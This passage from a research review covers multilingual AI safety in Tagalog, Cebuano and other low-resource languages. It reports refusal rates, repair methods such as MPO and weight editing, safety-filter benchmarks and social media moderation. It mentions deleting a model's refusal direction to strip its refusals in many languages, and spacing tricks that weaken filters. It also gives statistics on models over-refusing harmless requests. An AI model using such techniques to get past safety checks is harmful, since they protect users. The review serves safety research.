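Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three more: Belarusian, Tajik (a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic) and Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia). The model was Qwen2.5 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the share of harmful requests that it did not refuse, in per cent, and the separation score:

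| Language | Unmodified model | English direction added | English direction deleted | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 99.8 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 99.8 | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 97.7 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 99.1 | 0.065 |

Separation roughly tracks refusals here. Adding the English direction also more than halved the non-refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, so part of the refusal mechanism works in those languages too. But it would be a crude repair, because it would probably make the model refuse many harmless requests as well.

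Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik requests worked badly. With the Bashkir direction deleted, for instance, the model still refused 94 per cent of harmful requests in English. Ivanova concludes that refusal directions are only partly universal. But the result is compatible with a shared mechanism, because a direction calculated from a language in which the model hardly refuses anything may be mostly noise. The signal most similar to the English one also appeared in later layers for Bashkir and earlier layers for Tajik, so an edit to one fixed layer could miss it.

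These figures come from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked. They also include nonsensical replies as failures to refuse, so the 92 per cent for Tajik is not the rate of harmful responses. Belarusian has fewer native speakers than Tajik, but its similarity to Russian may help refusal training carry over, as similarity to Dutch may for Afrikaans.

### Repairs that change the training data

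In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues group repairs by whether they change the training data, the training objective, or the model's internals.

Good safety data in many languages is hard to produce automatically because a well-trained model may refuse to translate a harmful request. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) avoided this problem by replacing the harmful words in English requests with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. A model translated the harmless template, and software then filled the blanks with harmful terms, harmless terms or local names. From 2,500 English requests, they produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages.

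They trained four chat models on this data, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The changes, in per cent, with the first two columns averaged over many languages, were:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
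| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

The safety gains are large, except for Apertus v1.5, which was fairly safe to begin with. Some of the side effects are large too. Both Apertus models refused fewer harmless requests after training, but Olmo went from refusing almost none to a fifth. Llama did better on this measure, but on a separate test of harmless requests its refusals rose from 4.6 to 24.8 per cent. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels in the researchers' own data. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general training data contributed to the drop in mathematics performance.

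Refusal improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included. This suggests that a model doesn't need refusal examples in every language, and it fits the evidence for a shared mechanism. It is also encouraging for languages like Cebuano, for which safety data is scarce.

Training on English refusals alone may not be enough, however. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of 12 European languages, removes a model's existing refusals before retraining it, so that earlier safety training does not distort the comparison. Neuwinger and colleagues cite it as showing that English-only refusal training transfers unevenly to other languages.

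A model's safety can depend on the local content of a prompt as well as its language. When Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic terms in prompts with real local groups, institutions and events, most models became slightly less likely to give harmful answers. But the generic and local prompts often exposed different weaknesses, and some failures appeared only with local names. A translated test set that never mentions a Philippine politician or armed group could miss such failures.

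People can also write such prompts from scratch, as they did in eight languages, including Filipino, for the Aya red-teaming data that accompanies *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024). On this data, used as an outside test, Olmo's score fell from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent after Neuwinger and colleagues' training. All four chat models scored 2.1 per cent or lower beforehand, so there was little room for improvement. The overall scores also do not show how the models did in Filipino.

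Training a model on refusals can make it easier to jailbreak. The review describes a 2026 experiment in distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Researchers trained open-weight models on unfiltered refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points. Ambiguous refusals in borderline cases appear to have caused the increase, and filtering them out reduced it.

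### Repairs that change the goal of training

The method that worked in Swahili is Multilingual reward gaP Optimization (MPO). It uses the model's behaviour in its dominant language, usually English, as the standard for other languages. It starts from a "reward gap", which measures how strongly the model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

RG = (1/|s|) log π(s | x) − (1/|u|) log π(u | x)

Here x is a harmful request, s is a safe answer and u is an unsafe one. In response to x, the model produces s with probability π(s | x) and u with probability π(u | x). |s| and |u| are the answers' lengths in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Dividing by length stops a long answer from scoring badly just for being long.

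On 100 test requests, Llama 3.1 8B had an average reward gap between safe and unsafe answers of 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. This means that a typical token of the safe answer was nearly five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one in English, but only about 4 per cent more probable in Bengali.

MPO trains the model to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = E[(β RG<sub>t</sub> − RG<sub>d</sub>)²] + E[‖h − h<sub>ref</sub>‖²]

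E means the average over the training examples. RG<sub>t</sub> is the reward gap in the target language, such as Bengali, and RG<sub>d</sub> is the gap in the dominant language, such as English. β is a constant that keeps training stable. RG<sub>d</sub> comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so it stays fixed while RG<sub>t</sub> changes. Minimising the squared difference therefore moves the Bengali gap towards the English one.

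The other term protects the model's English by increasing L if training changes how the model represents it. Here, h is the model's internal representation of the English request, h<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen copy's representation of the same request, and the double bars denote the distance between them.

MPO cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama across six languages from 31.9 to 6.0 per cent, and the rate in Bengali from 49.5 to 12.4 per cent. Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell by less than a point, and its score in multilingual mathematics rose from 40.1 to 44.7 per cent. Gemma 2 9B was safer to begin with and improved less. Its average attack success rate fell from 11.0 to 6.8 per cent, and its Bengali rate from 20.3 to 16.5 per cent.

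The standard needs to come from a language in which the model already refuses well, though not necessarily English. When Zhao and colleagues used Llama's Bengali reward gap as the standard, average attack success rose to 58.2 per cent. For Qwen2.5 7B, which has both English and Chinese as dominant languages, Chinese worked better than English. The experiments used 100 machine-translated pairs of safe and unsafe answers for each target language, although the review describes MPO as doing without such pairs. They also used eight A100 graphics processors, which is modest for a company but not for most local research groups.

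The multilingual consistency loss, which the review also covers, needs less data and no example answers in the target languages. It adds a training term that rewards the model for representing the same request similarly in every language. The review reports better transfer across languages but gives no effect size, so the method is hard to compare with MPO.

### Repairs that edit the model directly

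The third group of methods changes selected weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) look for the attention heads that matter most in each language. These heads carry information from one part of a text to another. They train a second copy of the model to be harmful, calculate how its weights differ from the original's, and subtract that difference from the selected heads. This changes about 3 per cent of the model's weights and leaves its general test scores almost the same.

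*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a method that targets "safety neurons", small units that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. These neurons overlapped less between English and low-resource languages than between high-resource languages. The method calculates a change to the model's weights in one step, without further training, so that harmful requests in other languages activate these neurons more like harmful requests in English do. A penalty limits the change's effect on harmless requests.

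Both studies and the MPO study include Bengali, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each study counted as successful attacks, in per cent, before and after the repair:

| Repair | Model | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, as tested by Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 → 2.2 | 49.5 → 12.4 |
| Soteria, one edit for all languages | Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 26 | 34 → 32 |
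| Sparse weight editing | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.1 → 1.0 | 31.3 → 19.2 |
| MPO, as tested by Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.1 → 1.9 | 31.3 → 8.0 |
| MPO and sparse weight editing together | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.1 → 0 | 31.3 → 3.5 |

A drop in one study can't be compared directly with a drop in another, because the starting rates differ. The studies in the first two rows used the same model, test set and AI grader (GPT-4o), but the English rate before any repair was 14.6 per cent in one and 43 per cent in the other. Different instructions to the grader are a likely reason.

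The results from Liang and colleagues are easier to compare because they ran both methods on the same model. In Bengali, MPO worked better than sparse weight editing, and combining the two worked best. Sparse weight editing removed the smallest share of unsafe answers in Bengali, where the model was weakest: 39 per cent, compared with 81 per cent in English. It also slightly increased unsafe answers in Hebrew on both Llama models, from 109 to 115 out of 313 on one and from 39 to 46 out of 313 on the other.

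Soteria's results vary even more. The same edit barely helped Llama in Bengali but cut its rate in Tamil from 52 to 22 per cent. On the researchers' own test set, which includes political manipulation and deception, Soteria raised the rate for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 in several languages, including Thai (from 5 to 16 per cent). The paper's text also gives higher starting rates for low-resource languages than its table does, so its exact effect sizes deserve little weight.

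### Could these repairs work in Tagalog and Cebuano?

The published results for MPO, Soteria and sparse weight editing do not cover Tagalog or Cebuano. MPO looks like the most promising of the three for Tagalog. It needed only 100 examples per language, few enough for native speakers to check every one, and it still outperformed other training methods when the translations were poor. Cebuano is a harder case because a model may know much less of it than of Bengali or Swahili.

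For Taglish, the closest evidence comes from Singlish, Singapore's everyday mix of English with Malay and Chinese languages. According to the review, one training method cut toxic output in Singlish by 99 per cent without pairs of better and worse answers, which are hard to collect for a mixed language. Toxic output is only one kind of harm, so this doesn't show that the method would fix refusals in Taglish.

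A Philippine university could try these repairs on an open-weight model, but only the developer can apply them to a closed one such as ChatGPT. Researchers in these studies repaired models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of any gain in the largest chatbots is uncertain. Local developers who fine-tune a model on a new language also risk weakening its refusals, even when all the training text is harmless.

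Better refusals would help ordinary users more than they would hinder a determined operator. Someone who runs an open-weight model can delete its refusal direction, and deleting a direction calculated only from English requests also removes most refusals in other languages.

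## Do safety filters work worse in Tagalog and Cebuano?

Safety filters usually work worse in Tagalog than in English, though for a few the difference is tiny. In the main test, all 22 filters with Tagalog results scored lower in Tagalog, by half a point to 20 points out of 100. The difference can be larger in use than in those scores. At its standard setting, OpenAI's moderation tool caught about 54 per cent of harmful requests in English and 22 per cent of the same requests in Tagalog. There are no comparable figures for Cebuano, because the studies that cover Tagalog leave it out.

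### A test that native speakers checked

Many multilingual safety tests are largely unchecked machine translations of English ones. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) instead had native speakers edit, write or label the material in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. Their test has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Tagalog, Indonesian, Malay, Vietnamese, Thai, Burmese and Tamil.

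The general part takes 600 prompts, each with an answer, from three existing English datasets. Google Translate produced a draft in each language, and annotators edited every item. They were allowed to make an item ruder if people would write it that way. Every language has the same 600 items, so this part gives the cleanest comparison between languages.

For the "in-the-wild" part, native speakers chose local subjects, such as festivals, laws and public figures. They wrote one safe and one harmful prompt about each, in both their own language and English. Their list of harms included defamation, misinformation and false claims about voting, but the results are not broken down by type of harm.

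The "content generation" prompts are requests for a chatbot to encourage something that people in a country should not do, present it as good behaviour or explain how to do it, often in a blog post or social media campaign. These prompts look the most like an influence operation's requests, though the published examples are about religion and custom, not elections.

Only three of the fifty annotators spoke Filipino, but according to the paper, four annotators labelled each content-generation item. The Philippine labels may therefore be based on fewer opinions than the others.

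Tasawong and colleagues report results for 24 filters, although they give the number as 20 in their text. Some are dedicated safety classifiers, such as Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma. Four are commercial services from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Lakera. The rest are ordinary chat models that the researchers instructed to answer "safe" or "harmful".

### How much worse are the scores in Tagalog?

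The main score is AUPRC, which shows how well a filter ranks harmful items above harmless ones, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper gives the average loss against English for all seven languages together. Averaging its separate Tagalog results for 22 filters shows a larger loss on each set of prompts:

| Prompts | Average loss, seven languages | Average loss, Tagalog |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5.7 | 6.9 |
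| In the wild | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Content generation | 5.4 | 10.8 |

The averages hide large differences between filters. These are the results on the general prompts, from the smallest loss in Tagalog to the largest:

| Filter | AUPRC, English | AUPRC, Tagalog | False positive rate, English | False positive rate, Tagalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87.9 | 87.4 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 69.5 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.1 |
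| Gemma-3 27B | 89.3 | 88.2 | 44.2 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION-v4 27B | 90.9 | 89.7 | 40.6 | 48.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 84.7 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 89.5 | 88.0 | 37.8 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 90.7 | 86.8 | 38.2 | 44.6 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 93.9 | 90.0 | 12.0 | 15.1 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 76.1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 83.1 | 79.0 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 92.0 | 86.9 | 31.9 | 49.0 |
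| Llama-3.1 8B | 89.8 | 83.5 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 80.1 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 93.0 | 85.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 |
| LlamaGuard-4 12B | 92.6 | 84.0 | 9.2 | 25.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 92.2 | 83.0 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| LionGuard-2 | 85.6 | 76.3 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 67.6 | 16.3 | 17.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3 1B | 90.1 | 78.3 | 12.4 | 15.5 |
| X-Guard | 84.0 | 68.8 | 15.9 | 17.5 |
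| LakeraGuard | 82.4 | 67.0 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 91.3 | 71.0 | 32.7 | 21.5 |

Because 349 of the 600 prompts are harmful, a filter that ranked them at random would score about 58. LakeraGuard's 67.0 in Tagalog is only about 9 points above that.

GPT-OSS 20B does almost equally well in both languages, but it flags about a third of harmless prompts in each, which would annoy most users. LlamaGuard-3 8B is arguably the better choice for Tagalog because it has the highest AUPRC in that language and a much lower false positive rate.

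A newer version of a filter can be worse in Tagalog. LlamaGuard-4 is newer and larger than LlamaGuard-3 8B, but its AUPRC in Tagalog is six points lower. Within a family, though, smaller models tend to lose more performance from English to Tagalog. PolyGuard's smallest version does nearly as well as the larger ones in English but far worse in Tagalog.

### What happens at a fixed threshold

In Tagalog, OpenAI Moderation's AUPRC falls from 88.0 to 80.1, but its F1 falls much further, from 68.1 to 36.0. F1 depends on which prompts the filter flags at a single threshold. The published rates and the known numbers of harmful and harmless prompts are enough to calculate how many of each it flagged.

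In English, the false positive rate of 5.2 per cent means 13 of the 251 harmless prompts. If TP is the number of harmful prompts that the filter caught, then:

F1 = 2TP / (TP + 13 + 349) = 0.681

This gives a TP of 187. The same calculation for Tagalog gives 78:

| OpenAI Moderation, general prompts | English | Tagalog |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught, of 349 | 187 | 78 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, of 251 | 13 | 6 |
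| Recall | 54% | 22% |
| Precision | 94% | 93% |

Recall can fall sharply even when ranking changes little, because the filter gives lower scores to Tagalog prompts, both harmful and harmless. In an invented example, a harmful request scores 0.7 in English and 0.4 in Tagalog, while a harmless one scores 0.2 and 0.1. The filter ranks the two requests correctly in both languages, but a threshold of 0.5 catches the harmful one only in English. Lowering the Tagalog threshold to 0.3 would catch it in Tagalog too, without flagging the harmless one.

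Recalibrating in this way, with a separate threshold for Tagalog, could probably recover a good part of the lost recall. The best evidence is OpenAI Moderation's performance on the Tagalog versions of the in-the-wild prompts from the Philippines. Its AUPRC was 93.2, so it generally scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. But it flagged only about 28 of the 210 harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, which leaves a lot of room to lower the threshold.

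Tasawong and colleagues tested other thresholds for two dedicated classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, but not for OpenAI's tool. Both classifiers had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1, far below the usual 0.5. OpenAI's service returns a continuous score, so developers can change the threshold without retraining. Google's service returns one of only four levels, so developers have fewer thresholds to choose from.

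Recalibration can't improve how well a filter ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, which is somewhat worse in Tagalog. In Burmese, OpenAI Moderation caught none of the harmful general prompts and its AUPRC was 58.3, the same as random guessing, so no threshold would help. If only 1 per cent of Tagalog requests were harmful, OpenAI's filter would already flag about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one, and a lower threshold could make that ratio worse. The developer also needs labelled Tagalog examples to choose the threshold and some way to decide which threshold applies to Taglish.

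LlamaGuard-4 has the opposite problem, wrongly flagging 64 harmless prompts in Tagalog compared with 23 in English. Its recall on the general prompts is nearly the same in both languages, at 70 per cent in English and about 67 per cent in Tagalog. Tagalog speakers would mostly notice the chatbot refusing ordinary questions. With a higher threshold, the filter would flag fewer harmless prompts but miss more harmful ones.

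### Does local knowledge matter more than language?

Even in English, filters scored about 36 points lower on the content-generation prompts than on the general ones. Most of the drop seems to come from how Tasawong and colleagues scored ambiguous prompts, though they attribute it to filters' weak understanding of local norms and taboos. If they are right, local knowledge matters far more than language, which lowers scores by only 5 or 6 points on average.

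Annotators could label a prompt safe, harmful or "sensitive", meaning that it might upset some people without being harmful. Prompts without a majority label also counted as sensitive. In the main results, flagging a sensitive prompt counts as an error. This makes the task harder and leaves only 22 per cent of the prompts counted as harmful, compared with 58 per cent of the general ones. A smaller share of harmful prompts by itself tends to lower AUPRC.

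When the paper excludes the sensitive prompts, the average English score rises from 51 to 80, close to the 87 for general prompts, and the score for the Philippine prompts alone is 89. Filters did even better on the in-the-wild prompts, which are full of local names and customs but have clear labels, with an average English score of about 94.

So filters seem to handle Philippine subjects well enough when it is clear whether a request is harmful. They do badly on requests that Filipinos might disagree about, where it isn't obvious what a good filter should do. For Myanmar, for example, annotators gave the label "harmful" to a request for a blog post arguing that criticising Buddhism is acceptable. A filter that followed such labels closely would suppress legitimate debate.

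Scores for different countries are also hard to compare because the share of harmful prompts varies. Only 8 of the 215 content-generation prompts about Myanmar count as harmful, compared with 85 of the 215 about the Philippines. Random guessing would therefore score about 4 for Myanmar and 40 for the Philippines, so a low score for Myanmar is poor evidence that a filter lacks information about the country.

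Telling a filter to consider local culture helps only some models. This instruction raised Gemma-SEA-LION-v4's average score on content-generation prompts in the Southeast Asian languages by 7.3 points. The model's developers trained it on a lot of text from the region. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points and Llama-3.3 70B's by 2.7.

### Harmful answers and the chatbots themselves

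When filters judged chatbots' answers, they lost an average of 5.7 points across all the languages on the general set, about the same as for prompts. But LlamaGuard-4, which was too strict with Tagalog prompts, was too lenient with Tagalog answers. It caught 67 per cent of harmful answers in English but only about 41 per cent in Tagalog, with almost no change in false positives.

Tasawong and colleagues also tested chatbots without a filter. They measured the safe response rate, which is the percentage of answers that a classifier judged safe. The Southeast Asian figures are averages over seven languages, and the paper gives no separate results for Tagalog:

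| Chatbot | General, English | General, Southeast Asian | In the wild, English | In the wild, Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 86.7 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4 | 97.2 | 92.2 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 94.8 | 95.2 | 88.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 90.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 70.9 |

On general prompts, GPT-4.1 was about as safe in the regional languages as in English, while Llama-3.1 70B was clearly less safe. Llama also refused less often in the regional languages, responding to 78 per cent of general prompts there and 68 per cent in English. These rates include harmless prompts, so the rate for harmful prompts alone is probably worse.

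The grading makes these results less certain. LlamaGuard-3 8B graded the answers to the general prompts, and it misses more harmful answers in Southeast Asian languages than in English. It may have passed some unsafe answers in those languages, so the true gap may be larger. For the in-the-wild prompts, the researchers used one grader for English and another for the other languages, so part of the difference may come from the graders.

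Putting a filter in front of a chatbot makes it safer but less useful. When LlamaGuard-3 8B blocked prompts it flagged as harmful, Llama-3.1 70B's safe response rate rose from 85.4 to 95.0 per cent, but the share of prompts that got a real answer fell from 81.5 to 61.6 per cent. Passing flagged prompts to the chatbot with a warning instead gave rates of 91.4 and 69.0 per cent.

### Hate speech in Tagalog

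Platforms also need filters that detect hateful posts, which is a different task from screening requests to a chatbot. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 chat models on this task in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Each test case is a short statement that checks one skill, such as telling a slur from a quotation that condemns it. Translators adapted 655 English templates with a blank for the target group, and the researchers filled in local groups. Native speakers checked about 4,000 of these cases in each language, and the researchers kept those on which all three annotators agreed. The researchers also had an AI model write more casual cases, but annotators checked only 100 of these per language.

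The paper contradicts itself about which language is hardest. Its abstract names Tagalog, while its introduction singles out Vietnamese for low accuracy. The result tables support the abstract. These are the average F1 scores of the 12 models before any extra training:

| Language | Template cases | AI-written cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Indonesian | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| Thai | 71.3 | 67.2 |
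| Tagalog | 66.7 | 65.3 |

Tagalog is hardest mainly for the weaker models. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 12, had an F1 of 82.6 on the Tagalog templates, slightly above its 80.2 in Thai. Pangea, whose developers left Tagalog out of its multilingual training, had the lowest Tagalog score, 53.8. About two-thirds of the Tagalog template cases are hateful, so the scores are better for comparing languages than for predicting how well a filter would work on a platform.

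Training on a modest amount of labelled data improved hate speech detection in Tagalog. Ng and colleagues trained nine open-weight models on hate speech datasets that included 5,000 tweets about Philippine elections. The models' average F1 on the Tagalog templates rose from 63.7 to 71.3, and the best of them nearly matched o3. Their average in Indonesian fell slightly, from 71.4 to 69.7, perhaps because hateful examples were scarcer in the Indonesian training data. The improvement in Tagalog suggests that its scores were low more because labelled examples were scarce than because the language is difficult.

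In every language, models did worst on text that quotes hateful words to object to them. They also did poorly on negation, such as a sentence that denies an insult. Training reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. A filter with this weakness could take down a post by a journalist or activist exposing a hate campaign.

The paper attributes the low Tagalog scores partly to code-switching, but its translators mostly avoided mixed language, and the test has no separate Taglish cases. The paper also gives a Tagalog sentence as an example of hateful profanity, which looks like a mistake because the sentence means roughly "Damn, that was hard" and mentions no group.

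### Filters built for Southeast Asia

Two research teams have built filters for the region, and both report large improvements. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested existing filters, using Google Translate to put 29,604 English prompts into nine languages, including Tagalog. OpenAI Moderation's recall fell from 60 per cent in English to 29 per cent in the nine languages combined, and LlamaGuard-3 8B's fell from 59 to 50 per cent. OpenAI's tool also lost more than half of its recall in Tagalog on the other benchmark.

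They then trained SeaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter chat model for Southeast Asian languages, to act as a filter. Before this training, it caught 15 per cent of harmful prompts in the full test. Afterwards, it caught 97 per cent, and 99 per cent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. The training used about 14,800 prompts and two consumer graphics cards, which is within reach of a Philippine university.

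SEALGuard would probably do less well in practice than in its tests. Shan and colleagues trained and tested it on different parts of the same dataset. The harmless prompts came from a collection of ordinary instructions and most of the harmful ones from a separate safety dataset, so the filter may have partly learned to tell the two styles apart. The jailbreak prompts came from other datasets, but the training data included examples from those too.

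The other team is largely the one behind SEA-SafeguardBench. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, had AI models write requests and answers about local subjects, from food to politics, in eight languages, including Tagalog. Another AI process labelled each item by judging it ten times and averaging the results. After filtering, they had about 870,000 examples per language, which they used to train filters of three sizes. The table compares the largest with three competitors by AUPRC on prompts from their benchmark, with the Southeast Asian languages averaged:

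| Filter | General, English | General, Southeast Asian | Content generation, English | Content generation, Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard-12B | 95.9 | 93.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 94.8 | 91.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 55.4 | 44.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 86.0 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 59.4 |

On general prompts, SEA-Guard's advantage over Qwen3Guard is small, and Qwen3Guard is slightly better at judging answers. SEA-Guard's clearest gain is on content-generation prompts in the regional languages. Sensitive prompts account for much of the difficulty there, so SEA-Guard may have learned which prompts the researchers consider sensitive, as well as facts about the region. It was also less affected when the researchers inserted extra spaces into harmful prompts, which caused the other filters to rate those prompts as less harmful.

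Native speakers rated about 80 per cent of a sample of the training data as high quality and 8 per cent as poor. Only two of the 32 reviewers were Filipino speakers, and each reviewer read 100 items. The main comparisons use only AUPRC, so they don't show how many harmful Tagalog prompts SEA-Guard would catch at a fixed threshold. A Philippine developer would have to measure that before relying on SEA-Guard.

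### Translating text before classifying it

A developer could instead translate Tagalog text into English and run an English filter on the translation. The general prompts exist in both languages, so they can be used to estimate the most this could achieve. With a perfect translation, a filter would do as well on Tagalog prompts as on the English originals. OpenAI Moderation would catch 109 more of the 349 harmful prompts, LlamaGuard-4 would wrongly flag 41 fewer harmless ones, and GPT-OSS 20B would barely improve.

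Real translation is less reliable. X-Guard, one of the filters in the benchmark, is designed to translate text into English before judging it. Its AUPRC on the general prompts was 84.0 in English and nearly as high in Tamil (83.3) and Burmese (83.0), two languages in which most filters did very poorly. In Tagalog its AUPRC was only 68.8, and its recall was about 41 per cent, compared with 79 per cent in English. If its translation step was running as designed, poor Tagalog translation is a likely cause, and a better translator might fix much of the problem.

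Slang, insults and Taglish are hard to translate, and they are common in the posts where accurate filtering matters most. A chatbot used as the translator may also refuse to translate harmful requests. Translation adds cost and delay to every message, so it makes most sense for a developer who depends on a closed filter that is strong in English and weak in Tagalog. A developer who can choose the filter would probably do better with one that already works well in Tagalog.

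### What is known about Cebuano?

None of the four papers tests Cebuano, and SEA-Guard's training languages do not include it. Tasawong and colleagues say they left out many Southeast Asian languages because no safety benchmark exists for them.

Tagalog results are a poor substitute for Cebuano ones, even though the two languages are related. Malay and Indonesian are much closer to each other than Cebuano is to Tagalog, but the smallest PolyGuard model scored 77.9 in Malay and 84.6 in Indonesian on the same general prompts. X-Guard did far better in Burmese than in Tagalog. A filter could do better or worse in Cebuano than in Tagalog, and the difference could vary between filters.

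A basic Cebuano test would not cost much. Researchers could machine-translate the same 600 general prompts and answers and pay native speakers to correct the drafts. Tasawong and colleagues paid annotators 18 US dollars an hour. At that rate, if each pair took five minutes, one pass would take 50 hours and cost about 900 dollars. A Taglish version would need more original writing, because a translator produces one language at a time and people mix Tagalog and English in their own ways.

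## Do social media platforms moderate low-resource languages less well?

Social media platforms probably moderate low-resource languages less well, although the evidence is weaker than it is for chatbots and filters. Moderation error rates for these languages are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from users, former reviewers and activists, who describe harmful posts that stay up and harmless ones that disappear. In the Philippines, Meta has reviewers for Filipino and Cebuano but has not said how many. Some of its best-documented failures there seem to have little to do with language.

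### How Facebook handled one Philippine video

In March 2025, former president Rodrigo Duterte went to the Netherlands under arrest to face charges at the International Criminal Court. A few days later, a video on Facebook appeared to show a rally for him there. It was really footage of a protest in Serbia, to which someone had added chants of "Duterte" and a Tagalog protest song. It got about 100,000 views. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, later ruled on a reshared copy. The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2026) describes what happened at each step:

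| Step | What happened | Where language can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flagging | A classifier flagged the post as possible misinformation | The classifier needs to understand the post, and comments that express disbelief |
| Demotion | Meta temporarily showed the post lower in feeds outside the US | A classifier may be less confident in some languages |
| Fact-checking | The post joined a queue, but nobody rated it | Fact-checkers need the language and local knowledge |
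| User report | Meta closed a report about the reshared copy without human review | Users need to understand the rules to report a post |
| Appeal | A human reviewer decided to leave the copy up | The reviewer needs to understand the post |

Meta's classifiers estimate the probability that a post breaks a rule. If the probability is high enough, Meta removes the post immediately. If it is somewhat lower, Meta may only demote the post. It is unclear whether Meta's classifiers give lower scores to Tagalog text, as OpenAI's moderation tool does.

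Language was probably not the main obstacle in this case. The classifier flagged the post, which had an English caption and few other words. Meta left it up because its rules require removal only when misinformation could soon lead to physical harm or interfere with voting or a census. Fact-checkers had rated several similar videos false, but Meta did not apply those ratings to this one.

The Board agreed that the post should stay up but said Meta should have given the video a "High-Risk" label and treated it as nearly identical to videos that fact-checkers had already rated. Neither step would have required more Tagalog-speaking reviewers. A long political speech in Cebuano would be a much harder test of Meta's language skills.

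### What people report in four other languages

Elswah and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, made the broadest comparison of moderation across low-resource languages. They studied Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua (a group of indigenous Andean languages), but no Philippine language.

Over 18 months, they interviewed 69 people, including reviewers, company staff and content creators, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. These are the main survey results, in per cent, with the number of respondents worked out from the published percentages:

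| Language | Respondents | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about removals | Worried about misinformation | Worried about hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58 | 78 | 81 | 82 |
| Quechua | 161 | 42 | 69 | 71 | 77 |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41 | 62 | 75 | 77 |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22 | 50 | 79 | 76 |

The survey had no English-speaking comparison group, so it can't show that platforms treat these users worse than English speakers. Local digital rights groups distributed it, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Some of the removals may also have been justified. About two-thirds of the Tamil users who had lost content thought the platform wanted to silence them, while Kiswahili users gave breaking the rules as a main reason. The low figure for Kiswahili could mean that moderation in that language is accurate, or that there is little of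 it.

The interviews are more useful for understanding how errors happen. Contractors often assign reviewers content in dialects they don't know well. A reviewer in Tunisia might have to judge posts from the Gulf, where the dialect and politics are different. Kenyans review most Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania, partly because contractors want to avoid getting visas for foreign staff. Some reviewers of Tamil content saw only an English machine translation and weren't told the original language.

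Reviewers also described workloads of 700 to 1,000 items a day, or about 30 to 40 seconds per item over eight hours. Their training usually lasts two weeks and relies mainly on Western examples. Under these conditions, even a native speaker could easily miss a local insult or a sarcastic remark.

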